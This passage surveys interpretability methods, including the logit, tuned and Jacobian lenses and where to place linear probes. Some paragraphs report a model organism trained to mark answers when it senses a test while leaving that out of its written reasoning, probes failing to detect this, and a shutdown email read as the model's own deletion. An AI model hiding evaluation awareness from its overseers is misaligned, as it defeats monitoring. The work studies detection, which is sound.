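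Here p(t) is the final probability of the top token, and answer(t) is 1 at answer positions and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient d measures the effect of more text before the position. A positive e would mean that answer positions settle later than other positions with similar tokens, probabilities and context lengths. The next step would be to look for a difference in the task that could explain the delay, such as whether the model has to recall a fact.

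## What lenses show at earlier and final positions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate which token comes next. "Rome" is an unlikely continuation of "The capital of Italy", so at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is", an accurate estimate gives "Rome" a low score whether or not the hidden state already contains the answer. The absence of "Rome" at that position is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not yet retrieved it. The answer can still appear at an earlier token, as "Paris" did at "Tower" in Lincroft and colleagues' example.

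### The tuned lens

Several studies of settling depth used the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues. Its formula adds a matrix A and an offset b to that of the logit lens:

q(ℓ,t) = softmax(Norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ,t) + b(ℓ)) · W_U)

Within a layer, A and b are the same at every position. Training starts from the identity map, so the tuned lens initially matches the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the readout at the same position. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated this procedure on a set of yes-or-no questions and found that switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens made little difference to its results, though it used only one random seed.

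*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the faults that Belrose and colleagues found in the logit lens. Hidden states at different layers don't share coordinates, and the mismatch grows with the number of layers between them. If the change between layers is, for example, a rotation, a matrix can undo it. The logit lens is also biased towards certain tokens, and an offset can lower their scores at every position. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens fails entirely.

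In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the offset made its readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens at those layers therefore comes from the offset, which is the same for every token and text. The offset might account for some of the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early tuned-lens readouts, although they studied other models.

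The tuned lens translates hidden states better than the logit lens, but it still estimates the model's next-token prediction. At "Italy", it is trained to produce "is" at earlier layers. At the answer position, it can hide intermediate steps. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments up to 58%, then "Mars" and "red".

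### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a single hidden state predicts tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the aim is to recover "York" and "City" from the hidden state at "in".

Pal and colleagues fitted linear maps from a hidden state to the model's later outputs, with a separate map for each layer and each distance, from the next token to the one three places beyond it. They also tried transplanting the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, at the same layer, and letting the model continue. The most successful version replaced the words of that prompt with ten vectors trained separately for each layer.

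With the trained prompt, the model's prediction for the token after next matched the original prediction more than 48% of the time, with the best results around layer 14. A bigram baseline, which predicts a token from the one before it using pair counts from a large corpus, reached 20.1%. The linear maps did worse than the trained prompt, so some of the information may be in a form that only the model's own upper layers can decode.

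The 48% is a generous estimate. To test for "York", Pal and colleagues gave the model the transplanted state and the token "New". The bigram baseline only partly corrects for this, because a language model can predict more from "New" than a table of token pairs can. Running the trained prompt with "New" and an uninformative state would show how much the transplanted state adds. They also tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which favours predictable text. Accuracy rose from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

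### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what a state tends to make the model say at its own position or any later one. It starts from a derivative. If we change the state at position t after layer ℓ very slightly, the final states at t and at later positions change too. The Jacobian matrix

∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)

gives the size of this effect for every pair of coordinates. It depends on the prompt and on both positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over source positions t, over all target positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to the model's training data:

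J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)

The lens applies this one matrix to any state from layer ℓ:

lens(ℓ,t) = softmax(Norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ,t)) · W_U)

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens. The averaging is meant to keep a direction's usual effect on the model's output and remove effects specific to one text. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the averaging as central to the method.

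Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, spell out the reference procedure. It leaves out the first 16 positions, which also keeps the attention sink at position 1 out of the average, and the final position. In a prompt of 128 tokens this leaves positions 17 to 127, or 111 positions. Each one forms a pair with itself and with every later one, which makes 111 × 112 / 2 = 6,216 pairs. Only 111 of these, or 1.8%, pair a position with itself. (The procedure sums over targets instead of averaging. If all pairs count equally and all prompts have the same length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation removes.)

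Position 17 contributes 111 pairs and position 127 only one, so most pairs begin at positions with many later tokens. The lens then uses the same matrix at the answer position, which has no later tokens until the model generates them.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the average Jacobian to ordinary regression. Let y(t) be the average of the final states from position t onward. If the hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, then

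J(ℓ) = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the matrix that best predicts y from h by least squares. Under that assumption, the J-lens is a linear forecast of the model's average final state from now on, while the tuned lens forecasts only the prediction at the current position. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian and the layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error were largest at early layers and shrank toward the output.

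### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that two coordinates of the state at "Italy" matter, and ignore normalisation. The first raises the score of "is" at that position. The unembedding gives the second no weight, but an attention head at the next position copies it into a direction that raises "Rome":

| Coordinate at "Italy" | Effect on the prediction at "Italy" | Effect on the prediction at "is" |
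|---|---|---|
| First | +1 for "is" per unit | none |
| Second | none | +1 for "Rome" per unit |

If the state is (3, 2), the logit lens gives "is" a score of 3 and "Rome" a score of 0. For a Jacobian lens that weights the two targets equally, the scores are

"is": (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5

"Rome": (0 + 2) / 2 = 1

A lens restricted to later targets would give 0 and 2. The tuned lens is trained to match the prediction at "Italy", so its training does not lead it to connect the second coordinate with "Rome". Only lenses that include later targets detect the information that the model will use for its answer.

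The separation is less clean in a real model because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates. Hardly any direction therefore has exactly zero effect on every score. Information stored for later is more likely to cause small changes in the scores of many unrelated tokens, which look like noise in a logit-lens readout.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a direction at earlier positions in Sonnet 4.5 can have little effect on most predictions and a strong effect on one much later. They told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. At a comma in the user's message, "elephant" was among the top J-lens tokens. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". They then added the J-lens direction for another word, such as "lightning",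 at the positions of the user's message. In most of 100 such tests, the model reported the added word at the point in the reply that called for it. Adding the direction for "lightning" did not make the model say the word earlier in its reply.

### Changes across the layers

At the answer position, too, the J-lens can show intermediate steps that a next-token estimate leaves out. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. In the logit lens, tentative continuations such as "been" and "not" came first, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws". This is a single prompt, but Gurnee and colleagues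 report the same pattern in Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5's layers fall into three bands, based on their J-lens readouts. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they tend to name concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, they shift to the next token. In one example, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". At the token "ook", the readouts included "fruit" and "orange" in the middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the last ones.

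Neighbouring positions also become more alike in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked token at one position also ranked first nearby, compared with shuffled positions. This overlap was close to chance in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end. The middle layers seem to hold some content that several positions share, while in the last layers each position predicts its own next token.

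The readout's shift toward the next token in late layers partly results from how the lens works. After the last layer, the Jacobian is the identity for t′ = t and zero for every later target, so the readout must equal the logit lens regardless of what the model computes. Just below the last layer, few attention blocks remain to carry information to later positions, so the position's own prediction accounts for more of the average.

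It is less clear whether the early noise comes from the model or the lens. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change near the 38% mark without using the J-lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the state at that position moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% onward, it stayed close to one and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model does change around that depth. But the early layers might still contain concepts that the J-lens can't decode, since Yan and colleagues' analysis predicts the lens's largest errors there, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

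### Which lens is better depends on the test

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate concept, such as the result of the first step in a calculation. The concept does not appear in the prompt and is not the next token. They chose one position in each prompt and checked whether the concept was among the top k tokens at any layer, for a range of values of k.

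The J-lens did best on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and word associations, and larger for arithmetic, translation, rhyme and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. On those prompts, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a newline, so, as with the misreading at "Italy", an accurate next-token estimate did not reveal the concept.

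The order was almost reversed when the researchers measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens would therefore be a poor choice for measuring settling depth.

On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This result doesn't establish which positions matter. The paper's text says the researchers removed the direction at the position they were examining, but the caption says they removed it at all positions, except for rhymes. In another experiment, they swapped one concept for another at every position.

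### Are later targets necessary?

In the two-coordinate example, the J-lens succeeds because it includes later targets. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this also matters in practice. Their present-only version blocks attention between positions and measures only a state's effect on the prediction at its own position. Their future-only version measures only the state's effects on later positions. They report that their main results do not depend on such choices.

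Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison in Qwen3-8B, with lenses fitted on 200 examples. They first measured how strongly each source position affects each target, which they call the Jacobian energy:

E(t,t′) = ‖∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)‖²

Most of the energy is in a small share of the pairs. Some of these pairs lie on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same or close together, especially in later layers. Others involve a few special positions that affect many later positions or are affected by many earlier ones. The 1.8% of pairs on the diagonal can therefore have a disproportionately large influence on the average.

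They then fitted lenses from selected pairs and tested them on the same six kinds of prompt. The next-token score is the average number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, in which the top token is the actual next token. The concept score is the number of grid cells where an intermediate concept is in the top ten.

| Pairs in the average | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
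| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Same-position pairs alone keep 91% of the concept score, and different-position pairs alone keep 80%. So a direction that makes a model output "Mars" later usually also makes it more likely to output "Mars" now. The two coordinates in the example are an extreme case, at least among the single-word concepts in these tests. The result also suggests that including later targets isn't the main reason the J-lens outperforms the tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the J-lens's advantage to its method, which measures the effect of a small change, whereas the tuned lens learns any correlation that predicts the output.

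Dropping the weaker 80% of the pairs raised the average concept score by 18%, though the score on two-step questions fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. One weakness of the score is that a lens would do better by producing the concept at many irrelevant positions. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

### What the J-lens misses

A model may have information even when the J-lens shows no word for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked what part of speech the next word would be. After the part-of-speech question, words for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens readouts at three positions in the passage. After the next-word question, they appeared at none, although the model correctly continued with an adjective. The model must have used the information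 in a form that does not appear as words in the J-lens.

The J-lens also has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has no single direction for a name that spans several tokens. For "photosynthesis" it could give only the fragment "phot", and its success fell sharply as concepts took up more tokens. It would have the same difficulty with "Colosseum". Even for single tokens, some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise or from content they fail to recognise.

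Outside studies have had mixed results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens and the logit lens on Minerva-7B, counting the prompts in which each detected a word that the model had suppressed in its output. The J-lens detected slightly more in every part of the network, with 25 prompts against 21 between 61% and 94% of the depth, and 14 against 12 in the first 35%. In the early layers, each lens also found cases that the other missed. So for this model, the simpler logit lens also recovers most of what the J-lens does.

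Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognised that it was being tested, and to leave this recognition out of its written reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from hidden states at 11 points in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, always before the sign appeared. They computed 22 scores from the J-lens, based on how much probability its middle-layer readouts assigned to words about evaluation or deployment. None of these scores predicted the sign reliably, and neither did two other kinds of method.

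This is evidence against using the J-lens as a ready-made detector at any of those points, but weaker evidence about what the states contain. Donnelly and colleagues fitted every method to the original model, before the extra training, and averaged each J-lens score over a fixed range of layers. Averaging could hide a brief or unusually worded signal.

Wang and Reid show that examining only the residual stream can miss intermediate concepts. They fitted J-lenses to Mamba models, which replace attention with a recurrent state that carries information from token to token. In Mamba-2, a lens on this recurrent state recovered intermediate concepts better than a lens on the residual stream for all six kinds of prompt. On arithmetic prompts, the recurrent-state lens scored 0.795 and the residual-stream lens 0.460, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a transformer, a concept missing from the residual stream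 at the last position may likewise be available at earlier positions.

Editing experiments also suggest caution in interpreting J-lens directions. When an edit changed an intermediate concept in a two-step question, the models often output the new concept itself instead of the answer that should follow from it. The lens selects directions that tend to make a model say a particular word, so pushing along one may produce that word without changing the reasoning.

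### One map for all positions

The tuned lens and the J-lens both apply one map per layer at every position. An effect that occurs only at certain positions can therefore become too small to notice. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example, the head copies the second coordinate only from newlines, and that one token in 20 is a newline. The first coordinate has the same effect everywhere. Averaged over all positions, the scores for a newline with the state (3, 2) become

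"is": (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5

word stored for later: (1/20) × (0 + 2) / 2 = 0.05

A lens fitted on newlines alone would give 1.5 and 1. Effects can also cancel out across contexts. If the second coordinate raises a word's score in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it affects the word in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore treats coherence across distances and coherence across contexts as separate quantities when predicting what the lens returns.

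Some evidence suggests that hidden states at punctuation hold different content from those at other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained a more elaborate decoder, which describes Claude Haiku 4.5's hidden states in short phrases. At most positions, the phrases resembled the text about to follow, but at full stops, newlines and the tags that close a message, they were often comments on the situation. For instance, at the timestamp of an email about shutting down an AI system, one phrase described the shutdown as the model's own deletion. The decoder's training did not distinguish these positions from others, so the researchers think the difference comes from the states themselves.

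One could instead compute the Jacobian for a single prompt and a single pair of positions, without averaging. This gives the exact effect of a small change, but only for that case, and it mixes what a direction usually means with how the model uses it there. A compromise would be to average over one kind of position or one range of distances. Future Lens uses a separate linear map for each distance, but these maps too apply at every position in the text.

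Attempts to be more selective have helped only slightly so far. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out early positions and those where the next token was punctuation or another symbol, but saw no meaningful improvement. Yan and colleagues raised the concept score by selecting the strongest pairs, but they still combined those pairs into one matrix per layer, which the lens applies at every position. Neither group fitted a lens to one kind of position and tested it on the same kind.

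Such a test might not need much data, since a J-lens fitted on only 10 prompts in Sonnet 4.5 beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering intermediate concepts. Ten prompts of 128 tokens have 1,280 positions. If one token in 20 is a newline, about 200 prompts would supply 1,280 newlines. A researcher could fit one lens on those newlines and another on the same number of ordinary words, then compare how well each recovers a planned rhyme at the end of a line in Gemma-3-27B. Patching has already shown that the newline affects the rhyme in that model.

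## Choosing a position for probes

A lens applies one map at every position in a layer, whereas a researcher can train a probe on a single property at a single position, but then has to choose the position. Most researchers use the last token of the text or an average over all tokens. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, a benchmark for comparing such choices, notes that studies typically adopt one of these without testing alternatives.

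### The case for the last token

Only the last position can attend to the whole prompt. The model also computes its answer there, so any property that changes the answer must affect that position's hidden state by the top layer. These are good reasons to probe the last token first, but a probe may still fail to find the property there.

Training shapes a hidden state to help the model predict tokens, and a good prediction may need only part of the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the context in a single state as compressed and filtered. BERT's pre-training explicitly prepares one special token for classifying a whole sequence, as Agarwal points out, but a decoder's last token gets no such training.

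A probe can also succeed by detecting the predicted next token instead of the property it was trained to identify. Suppose someone trains a probe to identify the country from the state at "is" in prompts like "The capital of Italy is". In the upper layers, that state supports the prediction "Rome", so a probe that detects the capital will pick the right country. The same probe would fail on "The currency of Italy is", although the country is the same.

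Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, trained last-token probes at ten depths in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For probes that judged whether an answer to a question was true, AUROC peaked near the middle of each model and was only about 0.02 lower at seven-eighths of the depth. In Llama, for example, it fell from 0.960 to 0.937.

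One study used a probe on the hidden state at the last token of trivia questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly in at least one of six attempts. In Llama, this probe did best at the highest layer tested. At that depth the model is already preparing its answer, so the probe may partly detect the upcoming output.

### Truth

In "Boston is in the US.", the claim is complete at "US", one token before the period. Many truth probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark, use only the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this depends on the model carrying the signal from "US" to the period, and recommends a method that finds the relevant position in each statement. In its tests, existing probes also gave confident predictions at words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contained a claim. These probes may still work well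 at the period, but their scores at earlier words can't be taken as the model's running judgement.

The final punctuation mark seems to matter little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared bare statements, which end in a period, with prompts that ask whether a statement is correct and end in a colon. In the later layers, changing the colon to a period hardly altered the direction that separates true from false statements. Removing the cue "Answer" made that direction much more like the one from bare statements, so the preceding words can change what a probe finds at the last token.

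### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat software wraps a user's instruction in a template, which usually adds several fixed tokens after the instruction, such as a marker that ends the user's turn. These tokens can all attend to the whole instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

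They first averaged the states for harmful instructions that the model refused, and for harmless instructions that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal coincide in these two groups, so a difference between them could reflect either property. To separate the two, the researchers used the model's mistakes as test cases and computed

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

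A positive s means that the state h is closer to the refused harmful group. The mistakes mostly fell as follows:

| Test case | Closer group at the instruction's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Hidden states group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. Harmless instructions that the models refused often contain alarming words, as in "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?". Their states still fell on the harmless side at the end of the instruction, so the grouping there reflects more than vocabulary. Of the neighbouring positions that Zhao and colleagues tested, the instruction's last token was the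 only one where both refused harmless instructions and accepted harmful ones fell on the expected side in all three models.

These comparisons show only which difference is larger at each position. A probe might still detect harmfulness at the template tokens if it were trained there on harmful and harmless instructions, all of which the model had refused.

An intervention experiment supports the distinction. The researchers appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions, so that the correct reply was "No". Adding the direction found at the end of the instruction tended to change the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two interventions weren't fully matched, because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added only to the instruction, so the researchers added it to every token, including the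 template.

### Pain and pleasure in the last five positions

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for the best position near the end of a prompt. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 to win points, and one option came with a described feeling of pain or pleasure. Every prompt ended with the same request for a single digit. They trained probes in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, at each of the last five positions, and found these best scores in the residual stream:

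| Measure | Final token | Best of the last five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pain intensity, R² | 0.652 | 0.711 |
| Pleasure intensity, R² | 0.641 | 0.813 |
| Correlation with the scores for "2" and "3" | 0.707 | 0.985 |

R² is the share of the variation in intensity that the probe accounts for. The correlation measures how closely a direction from pain to pleasure follows the model's scores for the two digits. Both the correlation and the R² for pleasure peaked at the second-to-last token.

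This is weak evidence that the second-to-last token is a better position for a probe. The researchers trained and scored each probe on the same prompts, so the scores don't measure how well it would do on new ones. The best score among five positions also can't be lower than the score at any one of them.

The probes distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly from the earliest layers, but this was almost guaranteed with so few prompts. Ten numerical and eight verbal intensities for each feeling make 36 prompts if each appears once. Because each state has thousands of coordinates, a linear probe can usually separate 36 examples under any labeling. A baseline that used only word counts scored 0.741, which is puzzling, because the word "pain" or "pleasure" alone should separate the prompts perfectly.

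Pain and pleasure interventions at the final token had little effect. In the normal run, the score for "2" was 1.25 higher than the score for "3". Adding the pleasure direction at the strongest setting increased this lead by 0.94, while adding the direction that the unembedding uses to favour "2" over "3" increased it by 49.8. Replacing the final token's state with the average pain or pleasure state changed nothing. These tests didn't include the second-to-last token, where the correlation was highest.

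### The last token or an average

A probe with direction w can turn a text of T tokens into one score in several ways. Sadeghi and Becker compared three:

last token: w · h(ℓ,T)

average: (1/T) · Σ_t w · h(ℓ,t)

maximum: max_t w · h(ℓ,t)

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a weighted average whose weights come from a trained query, so the probe learns which tokens to rely on. (Any average should leave out the first token, whose very large vector can dominate the rest.)

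Whether averaging helps depends on how many tokens carry the signal. Suppose the property shifts the score by δ at k of the T tokens, and the scores otherwise vary randomly with standard deviation σ. At one shifted token, the ratio of signal to noise is δ/σ. Averaging reduces the shift to kδ/T and, if the noise at different tokens is independent, reduces the noise to σ/√T. The ratio becomes

(k / √T) · δ/σ

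Averaging the hidden states of all T tokens in a text is better than reading one token that carries the signal only if more than √T tokens carry it. In a text of 100 tokens, that means more than ten. Hidden states in the same text tend to vary together, which makes averaging less effective and raises this threshold.

Sadeghi and Becker's results fit this reasoning. These are their AUROC scores on held-out examples, calculated from the differences they report:

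| Property and model | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.890 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.928 |

For sentiment, which is usually spread over a whole review, averaging hidden states across tokens did slightly better than using the last token, although the gains weren't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For truthfulness, averaging did worse, significantly so in Llama and Gemma. Taking the maximum over tokens did worst throughout, but the comparison was unequal because Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the direction for averaged states, whereas for the maximum they applied the last-token direction to every token. The result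 shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others.

Agarwal tested 19 methods on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models. A method based on windows of tokens had the highest average AUROC, 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The overall difference is small because many of the properties were very easy or nearly impossible to detect. On six properties of intermediate difficulty, the window method scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher. Most of the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long and came with no question to answer, so there was little need for the model to collect the property at the last token. The method of computing the direction mattered more than the method of combining tokens, with a difference of about 0.15.

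Such passage vectors resemble text embeddings, which represent a whole text for search or comparison. But the benchmark tests classification, and search depends on distances between texts, so the same ranking may not apply for search.

The best method also varies between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used probes to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token worked best for the environmental task. For the other two, the best input was a vector made of the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens. Sadeghi and Becker took the maximum of the scores instead. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that averaging over the last 5 or 10 tokens was often as good as using the last token on one dataset, but often worse on another.

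Some comparisons favour averaging because they test every method at layers chosen for averaging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose averaging for its truth probes after comparing it with other methods only at the five layers where averaging worked best. Agarwal also selected each model's layer by how well averaging worked, although the ranking of methods was nearly the same at the other layers in the benchmark.

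Whether a probe uses the last token or an average over tokens can change which layers seem to hold a property. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied models instructed to avoid a concept. Probes on the last token detected the concept strongly only in early layers, while probes on the average detected it at nearly every layer. Someone who looked only at the last token might conclude that the model had discarded the concept. But an instruction to avoid a concept normally names it, so the average includes the hidden states at that word.

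### The same token at the end of every prompt

When every prompt ends in the same template token, a probe can't succeed by recognising the last token. But the shared token makes the states look more alike than they are. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Any two states then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, although their individual vectors are unrelated. Subtracting the average state at that position removes the shared vector.

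A probe's result at a template token may also depend on the template. When Zhao and colleagues removed the tokens after the instruction, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. A refusal probe trained with one template therefore needs to be tested with another.

Even a fixed rule such as "the first answer token" can pick out different kinds of position. In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia test, Qwen sometimes reasoned before answering, so the first answer token came much later than usual. They used the model's uncertainty at that token to separate two kinds of wrong answer. When they excluded 107 questions where Qwen reasoned first, the AUROC for this separation rose from 0.69 to 0.84.

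### Leakage of the answer's wording

A probe that seems to detect correctness may instead detect how correct answers are worded. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) measured how well a regression could reconstruct an answer's wording from Llama-3.1-8B's states at layer 14. R² was 0.086 for the last token's state and 0.191 for the average over all the answer's tokens, so more of the wording could be recovered from the average. However, a probe on the average chose the correct answer slightly less often than a probe on the last token.

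The same study found that picking the shortest answer gave 88.8% accuracy on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, so it excluded both datasets. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, a probe trained on HellaSwag itself was right 86.4% of the time, while probes trained on five other datasets scored between 31.6% and 64.3%. The tasks also differ in content, so wording may not explain the whole drop, but the 86.4% score doesn't measure a general ability to detect correct answers.

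### Positions with different amounts of context

*Monkey Jump* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which task a text belonged to. At layer 23, they were right 82% to 90% of the time at the position closest to the end and 47% to 57% of the time at the first position. The state at the first position contains information about only the first token, so this comparison mostly shows that classifiers do better when the state draws on more text. To test whether a model tends to store a property at a certain position, one has to compare positions that all come after the relevant words, as Zhao and colleagues did.

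More context doesn't always help a probe. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would mark a prompt as a test, and got their best results at the header that opens the model's turn. There, the strongest of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Further into the model's reasoning, scores fell close to chance on two of the benchmarks, although these positions could attend to everything the header could and more. On another benchmark, one probe reached 0.86 shortly after the response began, but with ten probes at many positions, an isolated high score needs confirmation on new data.

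### The best of 640 probes

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at 20 positions in each of a model's 32 layers, which makes 640 probes. The labels are coin flips unrelated to the text, and the test set has 200 items. The accuracy of a single probe then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

The highest of 640 independent values from a normal distribution is on average about 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe would score about

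0.5 + 3.11 × 0.035 = 0.61

That is 122 correct answers out of 200. A probe chosen in advance would do this well by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so a significance test that ignored the other 639 probes would be badly misleading.

Neighbouring layers and positions have similar states, so their probes make similar errors, and a real sweep is equivalent to fewer independent probes. The expected best score depends on that number and on the size of the test set:

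| Independent probes | 200 test items | 2,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.566 | 0.521 |
| 100 | 0.589 | 0.528 |
| 640 | 0.610 | 0.535 |

Selecting the best-scoring probe can also create a false difference between the last token and earlier ones. In this example, the last position has 32 probes and the 19 earlier positions have 608. With no signal anywhere, the best score would be about 0.573 at the last position and 0.609 among the earlier ones, so the information would appear to be stored before the last token.

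The remedy is to choose the layer and position on one set of examples and report the score on another. This may make little difference when the signal is strong and the test set is large. When Sadeghi and Becker did this, the layer they had fixed in advance scored within 0.006 of the best layer.

### A procedure

Suppose the aim is to find out whether a model represents a statement such as "The capital of Italy is Milan." as false.

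1. **State the property and when it becomes computable.** The statement can't be false before "Milan", so the candidate positions are "Milan", the period and any tokens after it. Decide whether the label means that the statement is false or that the model will call it false, and include cases where the two differ.

2. **Sweep layers and positions on separate data.** Train the probes on one set of statements, choose the layer and position on a second, and report the result on a third. Keep related items in the same set. TruthfulQA, for instance, has about seven answers per question in Sadeghi and Becker's held-out data, and these are not independent. Include an average over the statement's tokens as an alternative, and repeat the whole sweep with shuffled labels to see how high the best score gets by chance.

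3. **Control for the output token.** If the prompt asks for a verdict, ask "Is this true?" in half of the cases and "Is this false?" in the other half, so that "Yes" doesn't always go with the same label. In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) tests separately for whether an option is correct and for which letter the model will output. One can also remove the direction that directly raises the answer's score, as Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did for arithmetic. If u is the unembedding direction of the answer token, scaled to length 1, the new state is

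   h′ = h − (h · u) · u

   A probe that still works on h′ doesn't depend on that direction, though it may use other information about the answer.

4. **Confirm by intervention.** Change the state at the chosen layer and position, check whether the model's judgement changes, and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size. The probe's own direction may be a poor choice for this test. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked best with directions closer to the simple difference between the two groups' average states. Even that difference can have little effect where a probe does well. In Llama, it changed the model's preference for true answers by 0.333 at layer 14 but only 0.011 at layer 28, where the probe still scored 0.937. (The limit on side effects differed between layers, so the two effects aren't exactly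 comparable.)

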